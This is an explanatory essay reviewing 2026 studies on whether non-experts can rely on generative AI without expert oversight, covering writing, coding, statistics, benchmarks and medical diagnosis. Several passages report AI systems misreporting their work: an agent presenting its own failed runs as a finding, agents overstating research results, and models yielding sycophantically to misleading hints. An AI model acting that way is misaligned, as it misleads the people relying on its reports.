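Each participant outlined an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some participants IG's own AI tools, and IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5. The table shows the average grades reported in Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
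|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

AI raised the outsiders' grades for outlines by more than a point and the analysts' by 0.3, which brought all three groups to about the same level. In writing with AI, the marketers matched the analysts, but the technologists finished about half a point behind both. AI barely changed the technologists' writing grade. Harvard Business Review gives their average as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, while Rand gives 3.42 with AI. The researchers use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI stops closing the gap with specialists.

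The technologists may still have saved time. Rand reports that, across all participants, writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 minutes without it. If the technologists saved as much time as the others, they produced articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time. That could be useful to a company that needs a passable article and has no writer available.

The samples were small, especially for the analysts. If half of each group had AI, the analysts' average of 3.96 comes from about six people. If individual grades had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between marketers and analysts would extend about 0.7 points in each direction, which is more than the half-point gap the researchers call a wall. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the marketers equalled the analysts. The evidence that the technologists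 did worse than the marketers is stronger, because both of those groups were larger than the analyst group.

### Good drafts made worse

The technologists seem to have struggled partly because they "corrected" text that was already right. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (2026), by Candelon and the paper's co-author Bojinov, describes what participants said in interviews after the experiment. Technologists treated articles like technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They cut persuasive language whose purpose they did not recognise, shortened articles below the best length for search engines, and removed invitations to take action, such as to open an account. One data scientist admitted to not fully understanding the AI's catchy opening lines and to having "added random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing. The marketers used the same tools but knew what these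 features were for, so they could keep and improve them.

The effect of the edits depends on how good the AI's drafts were, and neither Candelon and Bojinov nor Harvard Business Review reports a grade for an unedited draft. If the drafts would have scored about 3.9, the technologists' edits lowered the grade by half a point and the marketers' edits didn't raise it. IG would then have done just as well to publish the drafts unedited, which would favour the view that people can use AI without expertise. If the drafts would have scored about 3.4, the technologists did little net harm and the marketers' knowledge of the field added half a point, which would fit the middle position.

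The researchers' remarks are mixed. Bojinov told Charter, a publication about the future of work, that people working in an area they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model", and can perhaps catch blatant mistakes but generally cannot improve the output. That suggests the technologists made the drafts neither much better nor much worse. Harvard Business Review likewise reports that many of them simply copied and pasted the AI's text. Probably some technologists pasted the text and others made good drafts worse, but the interviews don't establish how many did each.

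The grades also reflect one company's idea of a good article. Readers might well prefer the shorter, plainer version, and nobody measured how they responded. Knowing what IG wanted was part of the expertise that the technologists lacked, but some of that knowledge would fit on a page. A note asking for a minimum length and a closing invitation to the reader might have prevented some of the worst edits. Judgments about tone and emphasis are harder to write down, and the researchers think people learn them mainly by doing the work.

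### How far knowledge distance explains the results

Knowledge distance could explain the writing results at IG, but the experiment compared only three groups, which also differed in their habits and probably in their interest in the task. Distance hardly mattered for outlines, where marketers and technologists scored almost the same as each other both with and without AI.

Vendraminelli and colleagues therefore attribute the wall to the kind of task as well as the worker's distance from the field. An outline follows a template, and even a newcomer can tell whether a list of headings looks sensible. Writing the article requires many small choices, and someone outside the field may not notice that they are making them. The data-cleaning task in the BCG trial was more like outlining, because the consultants knew roughly what a clean sales table should look like.

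Some evidence appears to contradict the idea that knowledge helps people benefit from AI. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) describes researchers who found AI most helpful in their secondary field, where only 27% of them were highly confident, compared with 80% in their main field. A specialist in operations management learned little from it about her own subject but felt that it was teaching her about labour economics. In the IG outlines, the people who started furthest behind also gained the most.

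AI can easily help the people who know least the most, because they have the most room to improve, even if the finished work is still better when the user knows more. The researchers were also describing how useful the AI felt for finding unfamiliar ideas, and a newcomer to labour economics can't easily tell whether what she has learned is right. Unlike most non-experts, the researchers already knew how to follow up a lead and check it against other work.

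### Practice with AI as a rival explanation

Candelon and Bojinov advise companies to prioritize training in a field's fundamentals over training in AI, because IG's technologists fell behind despite being highly capable with AI tools. A small study of robotics engineers points the other way. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed four engineers at AKE Technologies, a firm that programs industrial robots. All had at least seven years' experience with the simulation software they used. On two days, eight weeks apart, they worked on six types of task from real projects, such as reversing a robot's path or programming it to stack batteries. Three of the engineers did each type once with a coding agent and once without, and the fourth missed the second day.

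The four engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The agent was competitive only on a highly repetitive task, writing the movements between every pair of positions in a set. The engineer who used AI almost daily finished two tasks with the agent. The one who rarely or never used AI finished none, despite ten years with the software, and the most experienced engineer, with 14 years, finished one. Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robotics.

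Inexperience with agents can also waste an engineer's expertise. The engineers in the study asked the agent to make every change, even adding a comma, and it often regenerated large parts of the code in response. As the conversations grew longer, the agent drifted away from correct solutions. Its first answers were often a good starting point, and an engineer more used to agents might have finished one of them by hand.

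The comparison between the engineers is very weak evidence, however, because it depends on one or two tasks each. Another possible explanation is that the engineer with the most AI experience was simply quicker at the work. That engineer had the same schedule of tasks as the one with the least AI experience, and without the agent was faster on all five types of task that either of them finished.

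Other features of the study limit what it can show about AI agents in general. Because of the firm's confidentiality rules, the agent had to run on a local server, using an open-weight model far weaker than the best current ones, and it could not see the simulated robot. The team lead who graded the solutions knew which ones had involved the agent. Above all, every participant was a robotics expert. Anthropic found only a small difference between intermediates and experts, so the middle position would not predict much difference between seven years of experience and fourteen. The study does show that domain expertise isn't enough when the tool is weak and unfamiliar.

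A larger experiment better supports the importance of practice with AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students, mostly engineers, spent three days studying how large language models work. Some were randomly assigned to use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the others 48%. Students' skill in using AI significantly predicted how much they gained from ChatGPT, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who began with little knowledge gained more than others, but only if they were skilled in using AI.

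The result may not carry over to other subjects. The exam was about language models, which gives people who are good at using them an obvious advantage. It also tested what students had learned, not what they had produced with AI. It is unclear how Anand and Idan measured AI skill, because they list it among the students' self-assessments in one place and say in another that they inferred it from behaviour.

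Anand and Idan's definition of skill with AI includes checking the model's answers for accuracy, which is difficult without some knowledge of the subject. In an exploratory analysis, students who started with very little knowledge gained no obvious advantage from ChatGPT over ordinary study materials. Anand and Idan suggest that these students may not have known what to ask or how to recognise a misleading answer. If so, some of what looks like skill with AI is knowledge of the subject.

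## The case that expert oversight is still needed

People who know little about a subject often gain the most from AI, but they are the least able to recognise a misleading answer. For this reason, some people want an expert to review the output. They also argue that models still make mistakes on expert work, and that whether a mistake occurs and how much damage it does vary from one attempt to the next.

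### Twenty attempts at one analysis

Perrett and colleagues took the task for their twenty AI-written scripts from a competition that the American Causal Inference Conference ran in 2016. The competition was about estimating the effect of a treatment that nobody assigned at random, a common difficulty in medicine and social science. If the people who take a drug are sicker than those who don't, a direct comparison of the two groups can make a useful drug look harmful.

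The organisers took 58 variables from a real study and simulated the rest, including who received the treatment and each person's outcome, so they knew the true effect in each of the 7,700 datasets. Contestants worked from a written description, without seeing the data. Each had to submit a single script that would work on every dataset and estimate the average effect on those treated, with a 95% interval.

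The researchers gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same description. They compared its scripts with nine entries by teams of PhD-level statisticians, nine more that the organisers later assembled from features of the best entries, and six simplistic or outdated methods.

The main measure was root mean squared error (RMSE). For each dataset *i*, it takes the difference between the estimated effect and the true effect, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome so that results in different units are comparable. It then squares these errors, averages them and takes the square root:

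$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{7700}\sum_{i=1}^{7700}\left(\frac{\text{estimate}_i-\text{truth}_i}{\text{standard deviation}_i}\right)^2}$$

Squaring makes large errors count for far more than small ones. A second measure, coverage, is the share of the 7,700 intervals that contained the true effect. A 95% interval is a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, so if coverage is only 70%, the intervals are too narrow and make the estimates look more certain than they are.

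| Result | Scripts | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 3 | An error message |
| RMSE above 100 billion | 2 | Absurd figures, on some datasets at least |
| RMSE between 1,000 and 3,000 | 2 | Absurd figures, on some datasets at least |
| RMSE of about 3 | 1 | Nothing, without knowing the scale |
| Less extreme, but worse than middle-ranking human entries | 4 | Nothing |
| Similar to middle-ranking human entries | 8 | Nothing |

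A user needs no knowledge of statistics to notice the crashes and the absurd figures. Throwing out those seven scripts would leave 13, of which five fell short of the middle-ranking human entries. That would cut the share of substandard scripts from 60% to 38%, which is still more than one in three.

Someone with only one dataset to analyse might not have seen an absurd figure, because a disastrous script could still have given them a believable number. RMSE squares the errors, so one enormous error can dominate it. The first script had an RMSE of about 219 billion, and a single error of 19 trillion standard deviations would produce that figure even if the script were perfect on the other 7,699 datasets. The paper doesn't report how the errors were spread.

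The narrow intervals are the clearest example of a silent error. Nearly all the scripts produced them, including the eight good ones, whose intervals were wider than those of most human experts but contained the true effect less often. Suppose an analysis finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, with an interval from 4 to 6, when a sound method would have given −1 to 11. The first result looks normal, but it presents a doubtful benefit as established. Even a statistician couldn't see the fault from the result alone. They would have to recognise it from the method or test the script on simulated data with a known answer.

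Expert review would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since many of the human entries also gave intervals that were too narrow, though generally by less. Only the first script had coverage close to 95%, and only because its intervals were billions of standard deviations wide.

### Why the scripts differed so much

All eight of the better scripts used causal forests, a machine-learning method, through a ready-made package called grf. The other nine scripts that ran used a weighting method that the model coded from scratch, and these produced every extreme result.

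The weighting method compares treated people with untreated people who resemble them. It estimates each person's probability of receiving the treatment, *e*, from their characteristics, then gives untreated people a weight of *e*/(1 − *e*), so that those who looked likely to be treated count for more. The weight is 1 when *e* is 0.5 and 99 when *e* is 0.99, and it grows without limit as *e* approaches 1. The third and sixth scripts cap *e* at 0.99, but the first and second, which had the two largest errors, do not. Perrett and colleagues consider a wrongly written formula the most serious mistake in those two scripts, but the missing cap probably explains why the errors became so large. Someone who doesn't know the method has no reason to check for a cap.

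The paper reports that the standard deviation of RMSE across entries was 0.029 for the human experts and about 58 billion for the model. Without the two worst scripts, the model's figure is 709, and two more scripts account for nearly all of that. The model's results were acceptable when it used the package and poor or disastrous when it wrote the method itself. Users had no control over which they got unless they knew to ask.

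### Objections to the experiment

Critics could object that the researchers used only one prompt, and that a better one would have produced better scripts. Perrett and colleagues reply that writing a better prompt would take knowledge of statistics and programming, so any improvement would reflect the prompt writer's expertise. That is a good answer when the prompt must be tailored to the problem. But some useful instructions are general, such as to use established packages and to test the script on simulated data. An expert could write these once for thousands of users, which would take much less expert time than reviewing every output.

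Another objection is that the model had no data and no chance to test and revise its code. The human contestants didn't have the data either, although they could test their scripts on data of their own. A coding agent would normally run a script before handing it over, and would probably have fixed the three crashes and investigated the absurd figures. It would be less likely to catch the overly narrow intervals, because that would require simulating data with known effects, which a non-expert is unlikely to request. The experiment doesn't test how much of this checking an agent would do unprompted.

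Eight of the model's twenty scripts were competitive, which shows that it can do good work. The researchers accept this but argue that consistency is part of expertise and that any automated process depends on it. They also doubt that human workers would check the code before using it, pointing to a law firm that filed documents citing cases that did not exist. How reliably people can spot such errors is, in their view, an open question.

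The human benchmark was demanding because it came from specialists who chose to enter a competition in their own subject. An ordinary analyst would probably have done worse. Hill and Scott, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-written the account of the original competition. Experts make mistakes too. The paper's one-line correction for the first two scripts combines values for only the treated people with values for the whole sample, so running it as printed would misalign them.

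The researchers chose Codex 5.2 as the most advanced model available for this kind of work, but much stronger models have since replaced it, so the 60% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often today's models would fail. Their broader claim that language models cannot reason is hard to reconcile with the formally verified mathematics that models helped produce in 2026. The argument for expert oversight depends on whether newer models still vary from one attempt to the next, not on whether models can reason.

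### Consistency in newer models

The best models are still slightly inconsistent on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark of tasks that people find easy, contains 544 prompts in groups of four closely related ones. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but on average they got all four prompts in a group right only 85.8% of the time.

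That is close to what random errors would produce, since four answers that each have a 97% chance of being right will all be right about 89% of the time. The same five models succeeded at least once in every group, so no group was beyond them, and users can't anticipate errors by learning which kinds of question to avoid. Across the 18 models tested, 73% of wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, so the figures may be a poor guide to errors in writing code or analysing data.

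A non-expert can look for random errors by asking the same question again and checking whether the answers agree. Running several of the Codex scripts on the same data would have shown that some of them were badly wrong. It would not have revealed the mistake in the intervals, because nearly all the scripts made it.

For longer tasks, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They scored consistency, robustness to small changes in the task, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. Their approach comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators care about how a system fails as well as how often. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Princeton's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a website presenting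 the same work, reports moderate gains on highly structured tasks and barely any on open-ended ones.

Part of that gap comes from the definition of consistency. The researchers run each task several times, and if *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score for consistent outcomes is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes a task in one run out of ten scores 0.64, the same as one that completes it in nine out of ten. When a model improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its score falls from 1 to 0. The score is designed to measure consistency separately from ability, but a user would rather have the improved model, so newer models may be safer to use even if their scores improve slowly.

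The findings on confidence are more troubling for people without an expert. If an agent could reliably flag its likely mistakes, a non-expert could send only that work for review. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide what to check. According to Princeton University, calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has stagnated, with different trends on the two benchmarks.

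AI models also still fail often on realistic programming work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on ten tasks using private code licensed from real companies, with eight attempts at each task. The best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. One task was to fix how a billing system charged tax. Each business handled tax differently, exempt customers paid none, and the system had to report any address the tax authority rejected without stopping the invoice. A program that got one of these rules wrong would still send out invoices, so a non-expert might not notice the error.

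That percentage is imprecise because it comes from only ten tasks, and as an average it doesn't show how consistent the model was. The average would be about the same whether Fable 5.1 always solved four of the tasks and never the other six, or solved each task about three times in eight. A company could learn which tasks to hand over in the first case, but somebody would have to check every result in the second.

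### Work judged by an employer's standard

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work instead of easily graded benchmark tasks, and graded the results by hand against the criteria it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In the test Hong published in November 2026, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so someone choosing between them on benchmarks alone would have missed this difference.

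Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but not as well as an employee. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model whether its work is good enough may not help.

An earlier round of 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, shows the mistakes more clearly (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Epoch's Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who had run such experiments would want to know why so many runs came back empty, but a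 reader who hadn't would probably accept the finding and might repeat it.

The leading models in that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing a person, because they may be meeting the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

However, work can fall short of Epoch's standard without being wrong. One failure was a chart by Fable 5.1 that was too cluttered to communicate well, a flaw that a non-expert could see and might accept. For a small charity with no analyst, work that meets 82% of a research institute's criteria could be far better than nothing if the missing 18% is untidiness rather than an invented finding, but the average score doesn't distinguish between the two.

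AI tools can also meet the standard on some tasks. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

AI agents have improved similarly fast at freelance work, but from a lower base. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judged Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Its work fell short on the remaining 84%. Clients could spot many failures in an animation or a product design themselves, but would find it harder to spot them in a data analysis.

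AI research is a harder test, since the aim is to find something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that tried to match a training technique human researchers had recently devised. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gains. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If agents overstate their results, people who rely on the agents' own summaries will be the most misled.

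### How experienced developers supervise agents

If people who understand code well still choose to check what agents write, that suggests checking is worthwhile. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience, and the observed developers chose their own tasks, often from their jobs.

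All 13 developers kept some control over how the agent built the software. Of the 11 whose tasks involved designing something new, most wrote the plan themselves, and the rest revised the agent's plan or had it polish theirs. The nine developers working in their own field carefully reviewed every change. Some then told the agent what to correct, while others edited the code by hand. One said that editing by hand saved having to explain everything again later. Survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time on average. They still enjoyed the work more than programming without agents, and rated the agents as well suited to their latest task.

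Four of the observed developers were working on something unfamiliar (one passage of the paper counts five). One wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program. The other three specified what they wanted and let the agent write it. They did not always read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour. Two refused to let the agent install software, and the third used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program as it runs, to find a fault in the agent's code.

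Even professional programmers reviewed less of the code when they worked outside their specialty, where they were less likely to know what a correct solution looked like. They still had general engineering knowledge to rely on. A teacher or an accountant in the same position could watch what the program does but would have little basis for objecting to what the agent installs.

Huang and colleagues' study records what developers do, but doesn't show that their reviews improved the software. People may also check more carefully while researchers are watching. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey of vibe coders, fewer than half of the professionals said they always checked carefully. Huang and colleagues did their fieldwork between August and October 2025, with models that made more mistakes than today's, and developers may since have stopped reading some of the code they reviewed then. Whether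 they were right to stop would depend on how many of the errors today's models still make would have been caught by those reviews, which neither study measured.

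## Whether non-experts notice mistakes

To measure how well people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers need to know where the mistakes are. They can plant errors in correct output or use answers that a model got wrong on its own. They also need to count how often people treat correct output as wrong, since a user who rejected every output would catch every mistake. Few studies do both. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where a case usually has a known diagnosis.

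### Business staff on the lookout for flaws

Virk and Liu tested whether business staff can spot a bad approach to a problem, not whether they can spot bugs in code. Participants never saw any code. They read plain-language descriptions of what the AI had done and found, which the researchers had checked against the code and corrected where necessary. Fawzy and colleagues, in their survey of vibe coders, nonetheless cite the study as evidence that people without training often miss errors in AI-generated code, even after an explicit warning.

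In the first of two surveys, ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development each assessed eight analyses of a television company's sales. All had degrees and used marketing data at least monthly, and none had worked in programming or data science. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

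The ten participants found plenty of real flaws, including technical ones, but caught none consistently. Many of the flaws on the final list were each noticed by only one person, and some that could have led to a bad business decision went unnoticed. For example, one analysis looked for the best way to maximise sales but considered only levels of advertising that the company had already tried. All ten participants missed this problem, although no knowledge of statistics is needed to ask what would happen if the company spent more.

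Most of them also failed to notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays. Marketers know that holidays affect sales, so this counts against the view that domain expertise is enough to catch mistakes. Virk and Liu think that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. Some participants wanted charts and concrete forecasts instead of statistical measures. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results."

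Participants sometimes objected to things the AI had done correctly. One thought the AI should have kept more data for testing its model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Acting on that objection would probably have made the analysis worse. Virk and Liu give examples of these mistaken objections but don't report how often they occurred, so their results can't show whether the participants' checking would have done more good than harm.

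A second survey, with 18 people, tested whether the flaws were easier to see when each analysis was set out as a list of separate steps. For half of the tasks, the list also gave two alternatives to every step. The clearest difference was for the analysis that tested only one price when it should have covered a range. Five of ten people had noticed this flaw in the original format. Eight of nine noticed it in the list of steps, but only four of nine did when the list included alternatives. With such small groups, these differences could be due to chance. The separate steps did little to help people notice the less obvious flaws.

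The surveys have no comparison group of data scientists, who might also have missed some of the flaws. A few items on the researchers' list are omissions that a reasonable analyst might defend, such as not adding a variable for the delayed effect of marketing. Survey participants also had no AI to help them look for flaws. In the BCG trial, such help brought consultants close to professional data scientists on a similar task. But the survey participants did get a warning on every page, a bonus for finding mistakes and a description that someone had checked for accuracy, which few people get in ordinary work.

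### Knowing that mistakes are likely

The vibe coders in Fawzy and colleagues' survey had similar opinions of AI-written code whatever their background, although professionals checked it more often. The groups differed most in how they handled errors. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code. The median answer was 4 among people with no programming background, 3 among novices and 2 among professionals. People with no programming background were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI again after an error instead of looking for the cause.

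Fawzy and colleagues interpret this as a gap between perception and action, in which people recognise problems but can't deal with them. Their questions don't quite establish that people recognise problems, because they were about AI-written code in general. Someone who follows the news might agree that such code is often faulty without knowing whether the program in front of them is faulty. The researchers acknowledge that similar answers to general questions don't imply an equally deep or accurate understanding of the risks.

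Users' reports that they check output have the same weakness. Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, surveyed 211 undergraduates after each of seven assignments in a course that taught responsible use of these models. Most students said they verified the output, usually by more than one method, such as reasoning through it, testing it or searching the web. The survey didn't measure how many wrong answers they caught, and Virk and Liu's participants missed most of the mistakes even though they were checking.

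People's own view of their competence may be no better a guide. For *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight students with a little machine learning experience a program that predicted whether people had high incomes. The researchers had planted three faults in it, and the students could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. Two students tackled all three faults, four tackled two, and two tackled one. The original program scored 0.16 on a measure of accuracy and could have reached about 0.32. The students' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the program worse.

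Those scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' results on a five-question quiz about machine learning, but did not closely match how experienced they said they were. With eight people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.99, though even the low end is substantial. The faults were in the program, not in ChatGPT's answers, so the scores don't measure how often people notice AI mistakes. They suggest that a little knowledge of the subject makes a large difference to what people can find with an AI's help, and that asking people how much they know is a poor way to identify those who have that knowledge.

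### Lay people and clinicians looking at skin

Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared non-experts with primary care clinicians more directly. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere showed both groups pictures of skin conditions, with and without a prediction from an AI model. Some predictions came only with the model's confidence level. Others came with similar images, a heat map of the areas that mattered most to the prediction, or an explanation written by a large language model.

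| | Lay people | Primary care clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a mole was cancerous | List the diseases that could explain the picture |
| Response to wrong predictions | Tended to follow them | Usually caught them |
| Effect of a written explanation | Most deference, and more confidence in wrong answers | Smallest gain in accuracy of any type of explanation |

Lay people became more accurate with the AI, mainly because it helped them recognise harmless moles. They improved largely by deferring to a model that was usually right. They trusted its written explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

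Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that a wrong prediction hurt lay people's accuracy more than a right one helped it. If, for instance, right advice added 10 percentage points to a person's accuracy and wrong advice took away 30, a model would have to be wrong less than 25% of the time to help overall. The model in the study was accurate enough for lay people to benefit overall. A tool can therefore help people who don't notice its mistakes, but whether it does depends almost entirely on how accurate the model is.

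The two groups did different tasks, which weakens the comparison. It's easier to adopt an AI's yes-or-no answer than its list of diseases, so lay people may have deferred partly because of the task they were given. But the study also found that the users who did worst without the AI deferred to it most, which is hard to explain by the difference in tasks.

### Radiologists with a good model and a bad one

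A study of chest scans shows that expertise matters among professionals too. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the study, which a team from Seoul National University Hospital published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 cases from X-rays and other scans. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers first worked alone, then repeated the cases with advice from one of two models, choosing from a list of possible diagnoses.

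One model, GPT-5, worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the scans and was right 76% of the time. The other, the older GPT-4o, worked from the scans themselves and was right 27% of the time. Readers with GPT-4o therefore saw a lot of wrong advice, all of it with a written rationale.

The researchers examined which factors were associated with "adequate interaction", which roughly means taking good advice and resisting bad advice. Greater reader expertise was associated with 2.06 times the odds of adequate interaction, and higher model confidence with 3.82 times the odds. The model's confidence made less difference for more expert readers.

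When the model's explanations were better, people were more likely to accept its suggestions, whether correct or wrong. Better explanations multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 0.79 and the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. For a hypothetical reader who accepts 80% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, those ratios would raise the figures to about 84% and 53%, making the reader worse at telling right from wrong. More expertise multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 0.54, which would lower the same reader's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 40% to about 26%.

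In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall. The model suggested a cancer called synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive explanation of the scan, rated 4 out of 5 for quality. The correct diagnosis was a different tumour, but four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, a diabetic man had a rare fungal infection. Three of five readers got it wrong at first, but all five gave the right answer after reading the model's excellent explanation. Much the same kind of writing persuaded readers in both cases, though the model was right only in the second.

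The study had only ten readers, so its estimates for expertise depend on a few individuals. AuntMinnie describes the readers as radiologists, so even the less expert ones had medical training, and the study doesn't show how a patient would fare. People with no training are unlikely to resist a persuasive wrong answer better than the less expert readers did.

Expertise can also reduce the number of mistakes a model makes. AuntMinnie's summary attributes a rise in accuracy from 27% to 76% to the radiologists' descriptions, but the two set-ups also used different models, so the descriptions can't account for the whole rise. A separate study of brain scans, also in *Radiology*, provides better evidence. According to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, a language model working from readers' own input was more accurate when the readers were more experienced,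 although the least experienced gained most from its help. A non-expert may therefore get more errors than an expert using the same model, as well as noticing a smaller share of them.

### What people go by instead

In their 2024 study *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana watched 16 people attempt complicated tasks in PowerPoint and Excel using two assistants built on GPT-4. None of them completed a task. One assistant was plain ChatGPT, and the other could also draw on the software's documentation and gave tips on wording requests. The researchers rated the plain assistant's PowerPoint advice as 37.5% accurate and the improved assistant's as 64.4% accurate. Half of the participants thought the plain assistant's advice was accurate, and three quarters thought the improved assistant's was.

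Thirteen of the 16 participants considered the answers relevant, and most came to find the assistants credible because they always produced a reasonable-looking response, whereas Siri and Google often return something irrelevant. One participant said that an assistant's output was close to what they had asked for, "so that made me trust it." But language models are very good at producing answers that fit the question, and an answer that fits perfectly can still be false.

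Participants showed some discernment. On the PowerPoint tasks, 14 of them trusted the improved assistant and only four trusted the plain one. Nine doubted the plain assistant because its answers were vaguer. The difference in perceived accuracy was not statistically significant, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a real difference. Khurana and colleagues have stronger evidence that people followed wrong advice than that they couldn't tell a better assistant from a worse one.

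Some of the errors were visible, but a visible error protects users only if they realise that the assistant made it. The plain assistant told one participant to choose a "Zigzag" option that doesn't exist in PowerPoint. The option was plainly missing, but the participant thought it was up to them to find it. More than half of the participants had similar trouble with invented instructions. Some blamed their own unfamiliarity with the software, and others suspected that they had a different version. Only three recognised that a language model doesn't always give factual information.

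People most often judge code by whether it runs. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, the typical participant in each of the three groups, including professionals, agreed that they usually run the code once to see if it works. This is a quick and sensible first test, but it can't show that a script has left invoices out of a total.

A model's stated confidence can be informative, but it isn't always. In the chest study, high confidence went with good decisions, presumably because the model was more often right when it was confident. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports an experiment that added misleading hints to dental and facial cases. When the hint appeared to come from an authority, the models' average confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Accuracy also fell more than confidence did, so the models became more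 overconfident.

Non-experts can give such hints without meaning to. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT for code to standardise the data, that is, to put all the variables on the same scale. This is unnecessary for the type of model in the program, so someone who knew the subject wouldn't have asked. ChatGPT supplied the code anyway, and the participant, who had no reason to doubt an answer that agreed with them, spent time on an irrelevant fix.

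Length and detail are even less dependable, because people respond to them in different ways. Detailed answers impressed at least one of Khurana and colleagues' participants, while the lay people in the skin study found vague explanations more convincing. In Bo and colleagues' study, ChatGPT answered broad questions with lists of sometimes more than ten suggestions. Students found these lists hard to sort through and passed over some good advice. Detail can influence doctors too. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that they may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray.

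Detailed reasoning may be more useful to people who can check it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked without AI, and the rest received uncorrected advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the results, reports that step-by-step reasoning helped most, and that a list of five possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. The primary care clinicians in the skin study did best with no explanation. Perhaps a radiologist can compare each step with the scan, while a primary care clinician looking at an unusual rash can only judge whether the reasoning sounds plausible, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

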